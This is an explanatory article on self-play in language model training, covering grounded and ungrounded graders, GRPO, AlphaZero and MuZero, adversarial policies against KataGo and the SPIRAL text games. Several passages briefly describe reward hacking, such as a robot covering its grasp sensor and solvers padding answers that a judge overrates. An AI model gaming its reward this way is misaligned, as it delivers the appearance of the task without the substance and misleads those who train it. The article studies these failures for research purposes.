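# Grounded and ungrounded self-play in language model training

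## The self-play loop and what grounding means

Self-play is a family of training methods in which a machine-learning system generates its own opponents or tasks and learns from the results. It comes from game-playing programs. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing itself in the early 1990s, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go using only the rules and games against itself. In games like these, a short piece of ordinary code called the rules engine lists the legal moves and determines who has won, and its results stay correct however strong the players get.

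In the last few years researchers have tried self-play with large language models, where a model writes problems, attempts them and trains on the outcome. The appeal is mostly cost, since human experts have to write problems with trustworthy answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, expect such answers to become harder to obtain as models reach or pass expert level. But most questions for a language model have no rules engine, so something else has to judge the attempts. This can be a program, a proof checker, a vote among the model's own answers or another model's opinion, and these fail in quite different ways.

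### Policies, rewards and the group-relative update

A policy maps each situation to probabilities over actions. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model's weights determine the probabilities. The model produces an answer by sampling one token after another.

A reward is a number that the training procedure assigns to an answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that answers with high reward become more probable. It requires no worked examples, but the model must occasionally produce a good answer and the grader must score that answer above the rest. If the grader gives a wrong answer the maximum reward, the update makes that answer more probable, just as it would a right one.

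Recent self-play systems mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematical language model. The procedure samples $n$ answers to the same task, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes for each an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. PPO, an older method, trains a second network of about the same size to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model.

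The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with those of the other answers to the same prompt. So if all $n$ answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the task, whether it got everything right or everything wrong. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate $p$, the variance of the rewards within the group is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at one half. This is why many systems reward the model for proposing tasks that it solves about half the time.

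Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) pointed out that it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. The division multiplies every advantage by about 3 in a group of eight with a single success, compared with 2 in an evenly split group. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and keeps $A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$. The arithmetic below uses this form.

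### Opponents and proposers

In symmetric self-play, two copies of a policy play a game against each other, and the result is the reward. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the games get harder without anyone planning a curriculum (the sequence of tasks on which a learner trains).

In proposer-solver self-play, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. Papers also call the proposer a challenger, conjecturer or generator, and the solver a reasoner or prover. The two roles can share one network. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes coding tasks and solves them. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each role its own small set of trainable weights on top of a shared frozen model, because the two roles' updates conflicted when they shared one set. The proposer can also be left untrained. One baseline in *Explorer-Zero*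 (2026) has a frozen proposer that writes tasks together with programs that check them.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a fairly simple version of the loop. In their main task, the model predicts what a short Python function will print for a given input.

1. **Propose.** The proposer writes a function and an input. A Python interpreter runs the function and records the output.
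2. **Admit.** An admission gate decides whether the task enters the training pool. The strict gate runs the program twice and admits it only if it executes and gives the same output both times.
3. **Attempt.** The solver sees the function and the input, without the output, and samples 16 answers.
4. **Grade.** A grader attaches a reward to each answer. In some runs it compares the answer with the interpreter's output; in others it counts how many of the 16 samples agree with it.
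5. **Update both.** GRPO updates the solver on those rewards. The proposer earns one minus the solver's accuracy on its task, so harder tasks pay better.

The next round starts with the updated proposer and solver. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems, a bad verdict in the fourth step also changes later tasks, because it alters the solver, whose results alter the proposer that writes them.

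### Grounded and ungrounded verdicts

A verdict is grounded if it comes from rules, execution, proof checking or an observed result. It is ungrounded if it rests only on a model's own judgment of what is true or plausible. Grounded verdicts can still be wrong. A program can pass its tests and still have a bug, which is why *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks execution below proof checking. Grounding matters because the verdict can contradict the model's judgment. A program's output, for example, doesn't depend on how confident the model is about it.

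To see how this affects training, suppose the proposer asks what Python prints for `round(2.5) + round(3.5)`. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so the terms are 2 and 4 and the output is 6. Someone who learned at school to round halves up would say 7. The solver samples eight answers, of which three are 6, four are 7, and one is 5.

| Answer | Samples | Reward from executor | Advantage | Reward from majority vote | Advantage |
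|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (correct) | 3 | 1 | +0.625 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | −0.375 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.5 |

When the executor assigns the rewards, the group's mean reward is 3/8, and the update reinforces the three correct answers. When the vote assigns them, the mean is 4/8, and the update reinforces the school rule and penalizes each correct answer as much as the stray 5.

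Pu and colleagues use a softer agreement reward, in which each answer's reward is the fraction of the group that gives the same value. Here each 7 gets 0.5, each 6 gets 0.375 and the 5 gets 0.125. The mean is about 0.41, so the correct 6s fall about 0.03 below it and the mistaken 7s about 0.09 above it. Training still pushes the model toward the shared mistake, but more weakly.

If five of the eight answers had been correct, the executor and the vote would have reinforced the same ones. A vote is a decent grader wherever the model is usually right, which is true of many tasks, but the rewards alone don't show when the vote has become unreliable. Suppose training continues until all eight sampled answers are 7. Every advantage is then zero under either grader, so learning on this task stops. The average reward is 0 under the executor, which anyone watching the run will notice, but it is 1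 under the vote, the highest possible value.

### The frozen judge

A judge is a language model that scores an answer without access to a reference answer. Its verdicts are ungrounded because they depend on which answers the model rates as plausible, even if its weights stay fixed throughout training. A frozen judge is a little like a rules engine in that its standard doesn't shift with the solver's answers, as a majority vote does. But if it made the same rounding mistake, it would keep reinforcing 7 in the example above even if the solver's majority shifted to 6.

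A solver can also find mistakes that stay fixed, even without intending to. GRPO raises the probability of answers that score above their group's mean, so if padding an answer raises its score, padding becomes more common. Chen and colleagues make the same point when they describe learned judges as optimization targets in their own right.

A judge's accuracy depends a good deal on its instructions. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 150 preference judgements in which length, formatting or tone could mislead the judge, with 50 of each type. Without a written rubric, GPT-4o-Mini chose correctly in 24% of the length cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 28% of the formatting cases, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. With a rubric, the figures rose to 66% and 74%. Because the items target known weaknesses, these figures do not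 measure accuracy on ordinary answers. They still matter for self-play because training moves the solver towards whatever the judge overrates.

One response is to retrain the judge as the solver changes. *DeepSeekMath* tried this because an old reward model (a network trained to score answers) may no longer be adequate for the current policy. It updated the reward model on fresh samples mixed with 10% of older data. Retraining may repair known mistakes, but it gives up the fixed standard that made the frozen judge attractive.

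### Where papers draw the line

Papers use different terms for grounding, which can cause confusion. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a self-play system from Meta that makes its tasks from documents, is presented in a paper that calls *R-Zero* (2025) ungrounded, because its proposer invents questions from scratch and a majority vote supplies the answers. The same paper calls *Absolute Zero* grounded, but only for code. Pu and colleagues call an agreement reward "intrinsic". Similarly, He and colleagues divide rewards into "intrinsic" and "external" and count R-Zero's vote as intrinsic. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) sorts systems by the outside source they rely on, such as a code executor, a game simulator or retrieved text.

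Yoshiyama and colleagues, by contrast, list majority vote alongside code execution and proof checkers as an "automatic verifier". Their subtitle, *Scaling without a Verifier*, means only that the method has no checker for the one hard problem it is meant to solve. An interpreter still supplies the expected outputs for every practice problem the solver trains on.

### Four things that can be grounded

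A self-play system can be grounded in some parts and not in others. Grounding can enter at four places: the verdict on an answer, the validity of a task, the usefulness of a task, and the information the proposer uses to make tasks. Much of the disagreement about grounding goes away when these are considered separately.

| System | Verdict on an answer | Validity of a task | Usefulness of a task | Information |
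|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Zero* | majority vote | agreement among the solver's answers | solver agreement near 50% | the model's own knowledge |
| Yoshiyama and colleagues | tests with outputs from an executed reference program | filter for crashes, timeouts, duplicate tests and constant outputs | pass rate near 50% | the model's own knowledge and one target problem |
| Liu and colleagues | match with an answer extracted from a document | format check | pass rate near 50% | 20,000 documents |

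Whether a task is valid is a separate question from whether the verdict on an answer is correct. A program that prints the current time runs without error, and an interpreter will report its output correctly, but "what does this print?" has no stable answer. Pu and colleagues therefore treat the gate and the reward as separate switches and train with seven combinations of them. Tasks described in English have a subtler gap. Yoshiyama and colleagues have the model write a reference program first and then derive the problem statement from it, which helps keep the two consistent. Running the program establishes what it outputs, but the model still has to judge whether the English describes that program.

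Usefulness is harder to measure because it depends on whether training on a task makes the solver better at other tasks. Most systems use the pass rate as a proxy. Yoshiyama and colleagues give the proposer a reward of $1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed. In the rounding example, the proposer would receive 0.75 if an executor judged the attempts ($p = 3/8$), but the maximum of 1 if a majority vote did ($p = 4/8$), even though the solver would be learning the wrong answer. An ungrounded verdict therefore distorts the measure of usefulness too. A grounded verdict doesn't fully fix this, since a solver can have a 50% pass rate on puzzles that teach it nothing of value. CPMobius, a system mentioned by He and colleagues, rewards its task-writer for changes in the solver's performance, which is closer to measuring usefulness itself.

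Code execution helps least with supplying new information. An interpreter can correct the model about any program it writes, but the model still chooses which programs to write. Liu and colleagues argue that a proposer and solver with the same knowledge drift towards simpler and more repetitive tasks, so they let their proposer read a passage that the solver never sees. The passage supplies outside facts, but the same model chooses the question and extracts the reference answer. If it misreads the passage, a check on format won't catch the error.

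## AlphaZero: search, learned evaluation and the rules engine

DeepMind published the first version of the AlphaZero design, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. It plays only Go. AlphaZero followed that December and also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both programs start from random weights and train without human games. DeepMind (2017) justified this by saying that human expertise can be expensive, unreliable or missing, which is much the same reason researchers now give for language-model self-play.

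The rules of Go determine the winner of a finished game but provide no way to score a position in the middle of one. AlphaZero scores those positions with a neural network whose first estimates are random. So even the standard example of grounded self-play has a learned grader, though such programs are commonly said to have learned from the rules alone. A good part of the design goes into keeping that grader accurate.

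### Choosing a move

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero's network as a function with two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position, including the last eight board states and whose turn it is, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each possible move, which in Go means the 361 points on the board plus a pass. The value $v$ runs from −1 to 1 and predicts the result for the player to move. In a game without draws, a value of 0.9 corresponds to a 95% chance of winning.

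The program could simply play the most probable move, but it searches first. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before each move, and each one works like this:

1. Start at the current position and follow the tree downwards, always taking the move with the highest sum $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$.
2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, add it and run the network on it once to get $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$.
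3. Carry $v$ back up the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and $v$ enters its average value, with the sign flipped at alternate levels because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

$Q(s,a)$ is that average value for move $a$ in position $s$. $U(s,a)$ is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

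$P(s,a)$ is the probability the network assigned to move $a$ in position $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has visited that move so far, and the sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores.

Suppose the constant is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to the moves in some position. Move A has a network probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.05. A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.174, and B scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25, so the next simulation tries B even though its average value is lower. After four more visits with the same average, B's score has dropped to 0.163 while A's is 0.176, and the search goes back to A. If those visits had found good positions, B's average would have risen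 and the search would have kept visiting it.

After the simulations, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and uses them to pick its move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it samples in proportion to the counts, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the current position so that every legal move starts with a nonzero probability.

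This look-ahead makes the program much stronger. In a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing whichever move it rated most probable, reached 3,055. The difference is 2,130 points, and a lead of just 200 means the stronger player should win about three games in four.

### Learning from the result

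The program plays both sides until the game ends. Code then scores the final board and sets $z$ to +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, from the point of view of whoever was to move. Every position in the game goes into the training data together with its search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the result $z$. The network's weights then change so as to reduce this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

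The squared term pulls the network's value estimate towards the game's actual result. The logarithmic term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gave a move 30% and the search spent 70% of its visits on it, the update raises that move's probability. The last term penalizes large weights, which limits overfitting.

So the network learns to approximate in one pass what 1,600 simulations found, and the next round of search starts from this better network. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then showed that the method also worked for other games. They set $z$ to 0 for draws, cut the search to 800 simulations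 per training move and kept most of the other settings. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a world-champion program.

The AlphaGo Zero team also trained the same kind of network on human games. This network predicted professional players' moves more accurately than the self-taught one (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. A grader that scored moves by their resemblance to expert play would have ranked the weaker player higher.

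### Where the rules engine comes in

Silver and colleagues list what AlphaZero receives from outside, and most of it comes down to three uses of the rules.

The rules engine supplies the legal moves and works out the position that follows from each, so AlphaZero never has to predict a move's effect on the board during search. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest.

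It also detects the end of the game, both in the real game and in the imagined ones inside the search.

Finally, the rules engine scores finished games. This score sets $z$, and it also replaces the network's estimate whenever a simulation reaches a final position. As a game nears its end, more simulations reach a final position, so the search relies less on learned values.

Scoring Go by computer required a choice of rules. Human players usually stop when both think the game is over and agree about which stones are dead; if they disagree, they play on. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode that this relies on two people reaching the same judgment. AlphaGo Zero instead trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a program score any final board without human judgment. The team went back to Chinese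 rules for tournament games. The "perfect" referee therefore exists partly because someone had already written a version of Go whose result a program can compute.

Even when a game's score is exact, the designer must still choose a reward. AlphaGo Zero's reward ignores the margin of victory. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) add a bonus for the margin to the reward for their program QZero, because earlier Go programs stopped playing for more points once the winner was fairly clear. Under their formula, a win by half a point earns a reward of about 5.35, and a win by 9.5 points earns about 7.04.

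The engine is also ordinary software and can have bugs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang discussed reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. He gave the example of a robot that learns to cover a grasp sensor with its hand. He thought reward hacking was very hard in Go, except through a mistake in the rules code, and he admitted that his own code had contained many such mistakes.

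### The value network as a learned grader

The value network does the job that a judge does in language-model training, but every finished game tests its estimates.

Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.9 and the player to move goes on to lose. The rules engine sets $z = -1$, so the value term of the loss is $(-1 - 0.9)^2 = 3.61$. Its slope with respect to $v$ is $2(v - z) = 3.8$, so the update pushes the value down. If the player had won, the term would have been 0.01 and the slope −0.2, so the update would have pushed the value up, but one nineteenth as strongly.

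A player with a true 95% chance of winning wins, on average, 19 such games for each one lost. Nineteen small pushes up then balance one large push down, and the value stays at 0.9. If players in similar positions win only 80% of the time, the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones until the value settles at 0.6. A single loss is weak evidence about a position, but an overestimate is unlikely to last if self-play keeps producing similar positions. The majority vote in the earlier rounding example had no equivalent of $z$.

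Search removes some of the network's errors before they reach the training data. Silver and colleagues note that Monte Carlo tree search averages many estimates, so their errors tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta search, the older method in most chess programs, can pass the largest error up the tree. Averaging helps when the errors are roughly independent. If 100 positions have independent errors of about 0.3, their average is off by only about 0.03. If the network overrates all 100 by 0.3 for the same reason, the average is still off by 0.3, however many positions are added. Correcting a shared error like this requires playing such positions to the end.

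AlphaGo Zero uses its learned grader to decide some games. To save computation, the program resigns when the search rates its position below a threshold, and the game counts as a loss without being played out. To measure how often this was a mistake, Silver and colleagues turned resignation off in 10% of the training games and played those to the end to get exact results. They set the threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned.

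QZero shows how much the early corrections matter. It builds on ordinary Q-learning, where the target for every move but the last comes from the network's own estimate of the next position. The last move's target comes directly from the score. With random initial weights, nearly all of the estimated targets are useless, and Liu and Wang report that training can fail to start. They fix this with an "ignition" stage that uses the game's final result as the target, much as AlphaZero does throughout training.

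### MuZero: a learned model of the game

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, took the rules engine out of the search. One network turns the current board into a list of numbers, another predicts how a move changes that list, and a third predicts a value and move probabilities from it. The search checks which moves are legal in the actual position, but further down the tree it relies entirely on these predictions, without filtering out illegal moves or checking whether the game has ended. MuZero still matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and the same method learned Atari video games without being given a simulator to plan with.

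It could do this because it kept playing real games. Go's ko rule, for example, forbids a player from recapturing immediately when that would restore the previous position. A learned model that doesn't reflect this rule will lead to plans with illegal recaptures. When those plans fail in real games, the results are worse than predicted, and training reduces the difference.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero | QZero |
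|---|---|---|---|
| Future positions during search | rules engine | learned model | no search in training |
| Value of an unfinished game | learned | learned | learned |
| Result of a finished game | rules engine | rules engine | rules engine |

Like MuZero's model of the board, a language model that predicts what programs will print can be wrong about many of them and still improve, as long as someone eventually runs the programs.

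### What a perfect referee does not guarantee

The result $z$ is the outcome of a game between two copies of the current program. It can differ from the outcome against another opponent or under perfect play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, a strong open-source program in the style of AlphaZero. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it doesn't play Go well in general. Its most effective strategy is to get KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts have learned to use this strategy without a computer's help.

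The rules engine scored all of these games correctly. The fault was in the learned evaluation, which was badly wrong about a kind of position that KataGo's own games had presumably rarely produced. Averaging over a search tree doesn't remove the error, because the evaluation makes the same error in all positions with such a ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: adding the missing games by training on hand-built positions of the troublesome kind, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different network architecture. Some stopped the attacks that were already known, but none held up against freshly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the ring. This is rather discouraging, since Go ought to be one of the easier places to fix such a problem, because anyone with enough computing power can generate as many correctly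 scored games as they like.

The gap between strong and perfect play also appears in much smaller games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu tested AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp, where they could compute the right moves exactly. In Chomp, players take turns biting a rectangular bar of chocolate. Each bite removes a square and everything above it and to its right, and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. Every position has a Grundy number, which is zero exactly when the player to move will lose against perfect play. A perfect player in a winning position therefore always leaves the opponent a position with Grundy number zero. AlphaZero played both games well, but it strayed from optimal play in Connect Four and didn't consistently leave its opponent zero positions in Chomp.

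A small case shows how exact scoring can still reward a mistake like this. Suppose the only squares left are the poisoned corner, an arm of three squares going up from it and another of three going right. The player to move loses against correct play, because the opponent can always even up the arms. Suppose instead that a player leaves arms of three and two. The opponent could win by biting one square off the longer arm, but it is a copy of the same network and may well miss this move. If it does and the player who blundered goes on to win, every position in which that player was to move gets $z = +1$, including the one where the blunder happened.

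Kong and colleagues also added the exactly computed moves as extra training targets. On a 10×11 Chomp board, the program then agreed with perfect play throughout its games. On a 9×10 board, agreement was high but incomplete. In Connect Four, the program still made mistakes, but the first one came later. The improvement came from a signal about individual moves, which the result of a game doesn't contain.

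### Why tree search is hard to apply to text

Tree search gives AlphaZero a target for every move, whereas the game's result gives only one number for several hundred moves. When Jang instead trained a network only on the moves from games it had won, its win rate against KataGo levelled off at about 50%, according to Dwarkesh Patel's study cards for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode. Patel explains this with a rough estimate that in 100 games of 300 moves between equal players, perhaps one game is decided by a truly better move. The other wins are luck, so a network trained on the winner's moves copies that useful move along with thousands that made no difference.

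Reinforcement learning for language models looks more like Jang's failed run than like AlphaZero. Under GRPO with a single final reward, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, and some answers are over 100,000 tokens long, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast page. Silver and colleagues claim only that AlphaGo's search *usually* selects much stronger moves than the network alone, and the attacks on KataGo show that search sometimes doesn't. The podcast page slightly overstates this when it describes the search as suggesting a strictly better move every time.

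Text is difficult to search partly because it has so many possible continuations. With 1,600 simulations and at most 362 moves, AlphaGo Zero could in principle try every move in a position four times. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so two tokens already allow billions of combinations. Treating a whole reasoning step as one move makes the tree shallower, but then there is no fixed list of possible moves. Jang remarks on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model will probably never sample the same step twice. The bonus $U$ depends on comparing visit counts, so it does very little to guide the search if every newly sampled step has a count of zero. A designer can sample a handful of steps and search only among those, but the search can't find a good step that wasn't sampled.

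The other difficulty is estimating the value of half-finished work. A Go board shows everything that matters for the rest of the game apart from a little history, and the network trains on millions of finished games. A half-finished argument can look hopeless until someone notices the one step that completes it. Having the model complete the argument many times and counting the successes measures its value directly, but takes a lot of compute. It takes about 200 completions from each of two steps to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one by two standard errors. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, evaluates each new position with a single run of its network.

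DeepSeek's researchers ran into both problems when they tried tree search while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. According to the summary of their paper in Patel's cards for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the possible next thoughts were effectively unlimited, and it was much harder to train a model to predict whether a partial solution would succeed than to train one to evaluate Go positions. They dropped tree search and trained R1 on the results of complete answers.

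It's not clear how much this failure proves, because even Go doesn't need search during training. Liu and Wang trained QZero for five months on seven graphics cards, and they put its strength at about the level of AlphaGo, but below AlphaGo Zero. QZero learned from a large store of games and the score at the end of each one, without a search tree to supply better moves. Language-model training may therefore get a long way without search if the scores for finished outputs are good enough.

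Search has not failed everywhere in language. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang says the question is still open. He expects tree search to suit mathematics better than business negotiation, for example, because in mathematics one can back up from a failed line and see which paths look promising. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that searches for formal proofs, fits this expectation, since a proof checker tests each step the system tries.

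Guan and colleagues at Microsoft also got tree search to work for mathematics written in ordinary language. Their system *rStar-Math* (2025) writes each step of a solution with accompanying Python code and discards the step if the code doesn't run. It rates the remaining steps by how often they lead to the right final answer, and a second model learns from these ratings which steps to prefer. After four rounds of training on 747,000 problems, and with search at test time, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The training problems came with known answers, so the researchers could rate a partial solution by completing it and checking the result.

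## Competition between copies of a model: language games and debate

AlphaZero trains against a copy of itself, and this opponent matters as much as the rules that decide who wins. Researchers have tried to give language models a similar opponent in text games, where the rules decide the winner, and in debates over a question, where a judge does.

### What a zero-sum game guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Let $u(x, y)$ be the first player's expected payoff when she uses strategy $x$ and her opponent uses $y$, where a strategy can mix several moves at random. The opponent's payoff is $-u(x, y)$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many strategies satisfies the minimax condition:

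$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

The left side is the most the first player can secure if the opponent knows her strategy and picks the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold her to. Since the two are equal, there is a pair of strategies, called an equilibrium, from which neither player gains by deviating. The first player's equilibrium strategy gets her at least $v$ on average against any opponent, even one who knows her strategy. If the players take turns going first, $v$ is zero, so she at worst breaks even on average.

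A program can in principle learn unexploitable play by playing only against copies of itself. A copy is also a well-matched opponent, since each side wins about half the time and win-or-lose rewards provide the most information at that rate.

The guarantee depends on exact payoffs. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss scores −1, but the referee wrongly awards rock a quarter of its games against paper. Paper's expected payoff against rock drops from 1 to 0.5, and the equilibrium moves from one third each to 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Both copies still break even in self-play, so the error doesn't show in their average scores. But under the real rules, someone who always plays paper beats this strategy by an average of 0.2 points a game.

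It also depends on opposed interests and enough exploration. If both players can gain from the same outcome, there is no single value $v$ that each can secure. A learner that never tries the move that refutes its own play will not discover the flaw, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones showed. Even with good exploration, self-play can cycle. A policy that overplays rock trains its copy to play paper, which makes scissors the better reply, and so on. Some algorithms guarantee that the average over all past versions approaches equilibrium, but the usual updates for language models have no such guarantee.

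Little of this carries over to a proposer and a solver, although they also look like opponents. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, the proposer earns one minus the solver's accuracy. The two payoffs always add up to one, so the theorem applies, but it guarantees the solver roughly zero. A chess player can't invent a position in which the opponent has already lost, but a proposer can do the equivalent by asking for the output of a program that scrambles text with a cryptographic hash function. The program runs and gives the same output every time, so it passes the strict gate, but the solver has practically no chance of predicting the result.

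Rewarding the proposer most when the solver succeeds 50% of the time avoids that problem, but the two roles' interests are no longer always opposed. Both receive more reward when the solver improves from 20% to 50% on a task, while the proposer receives less when the solver improves from 50% to 80%. The proposer is then closer to a teacher than to an opponent, and the minimax theorem can't be used to determine whether it teaches well.

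### SPIRAL: text games with fixed rules

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the zero-sum game and the rules engine but replaces the player with a language model. The model plays three games in text: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker with one betting round) and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources they value differently. A single network plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which side it is playing. Each turn, it writes its reasoning and then a move. Code updates the game and at the end gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, or 0 to both for a draw. The negotiation game is zero-sum only because of this scoring, since a trade can leave both players with goods they value more.

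One technical problem is that the seats are unequal. Late in training, the player who moved first won 62.4% of the self-play games. The average reward over both seats is always zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the update would treat a win from the easier seat as just as impressive as one from the harder seat. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and seat $p$, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation:

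$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\, b_{G,p} + 0.05\, R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

If the first player wins 62.4% of games and there are no draws, the first player's average reward is about 0.25. A win then has an advantage of 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second. When the researchers removed the separate averages, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

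Training on the three games with the averages raised the mean score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Three runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same result. Models that started with more training improved less, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gaining 2.0 points and a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model gaining 1.4.

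This result is surprising because the minimax theorem guarantees good play in the game, not skill at algebra. The researchers attribute it to general habits of reasoning learned from the games. They had GPT-4.1 classify 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions, and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions late in training. But case analysis is common in mathematics anyway, so the similar percentages don't show that the model learned it from poker.

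Imitating 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B raised the small model's score to 39.7, more than half of the full gain, without the small model playing any games itself. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4. A three-card poker game seems unlikely to teach enough mathematics to explain a nine-point gain, so I would guess that much of the gain comes from drawing out reasoning the model had already picked up in pretraining.

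However, the opponent mattered. When the model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, it ended at 33.4 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29.6 with Mistral Small 3, both below the untrained model. Liu and colleagues argue that it learned to exploit a static opponent, since its win rate against Gemini rose to 62.5%. But it had won none of those games at step 16, so it may also have had little to learn from early on. Under self-play, it won 50% to 53% of its games against a version 16 steps older.

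Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers scored 46.0, slightly better than the games. Adding the games afterwards raised the score to 47.9.

### Later tests of the transfer

Three other groups, each proposing its own method, have since trained models on SPIRAL's games or run its code. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the official code on the same small model. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason at length. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the small model imitate a larger one playing the three games before starting self-play.

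| Test | Starting model | Mean before self-play | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.1 | 37.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base after imitation | 60.6 | 62.5 |

The first two rows average the same eight benchmarks, and the other two use different sets. Scores improved every time, but by much less than in the original. In the rerun by Feng and colleagues, about half of the gain comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, while the score on the AMC competition problems fell from 50 to 45. Their training used about 30 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 200 for the original, which may explain some of the difference. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, the entire gain comes from two benchmarks, and the changes on the other five roughly cancel out.

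Li and colleagues also ran the most useful controls, which suggest that most of the benefit comes from the larger model's written reasoning and rather little from the contest. Imitating the larger model's games added 15.1 points to Qwen3-4B-Base, while subsequent self-play on the three games added between 0.2 and 1.9 points across four models. When they kept the game prompts and moves but deleted the reasoning, the score fell from 45.5 to 28.8, so the benefit doesn't come from learning the answer format. When the larger model solved ordinary reasoning problems instead of playing games, the student scored 60.8, almost exactly the same as with the three games.

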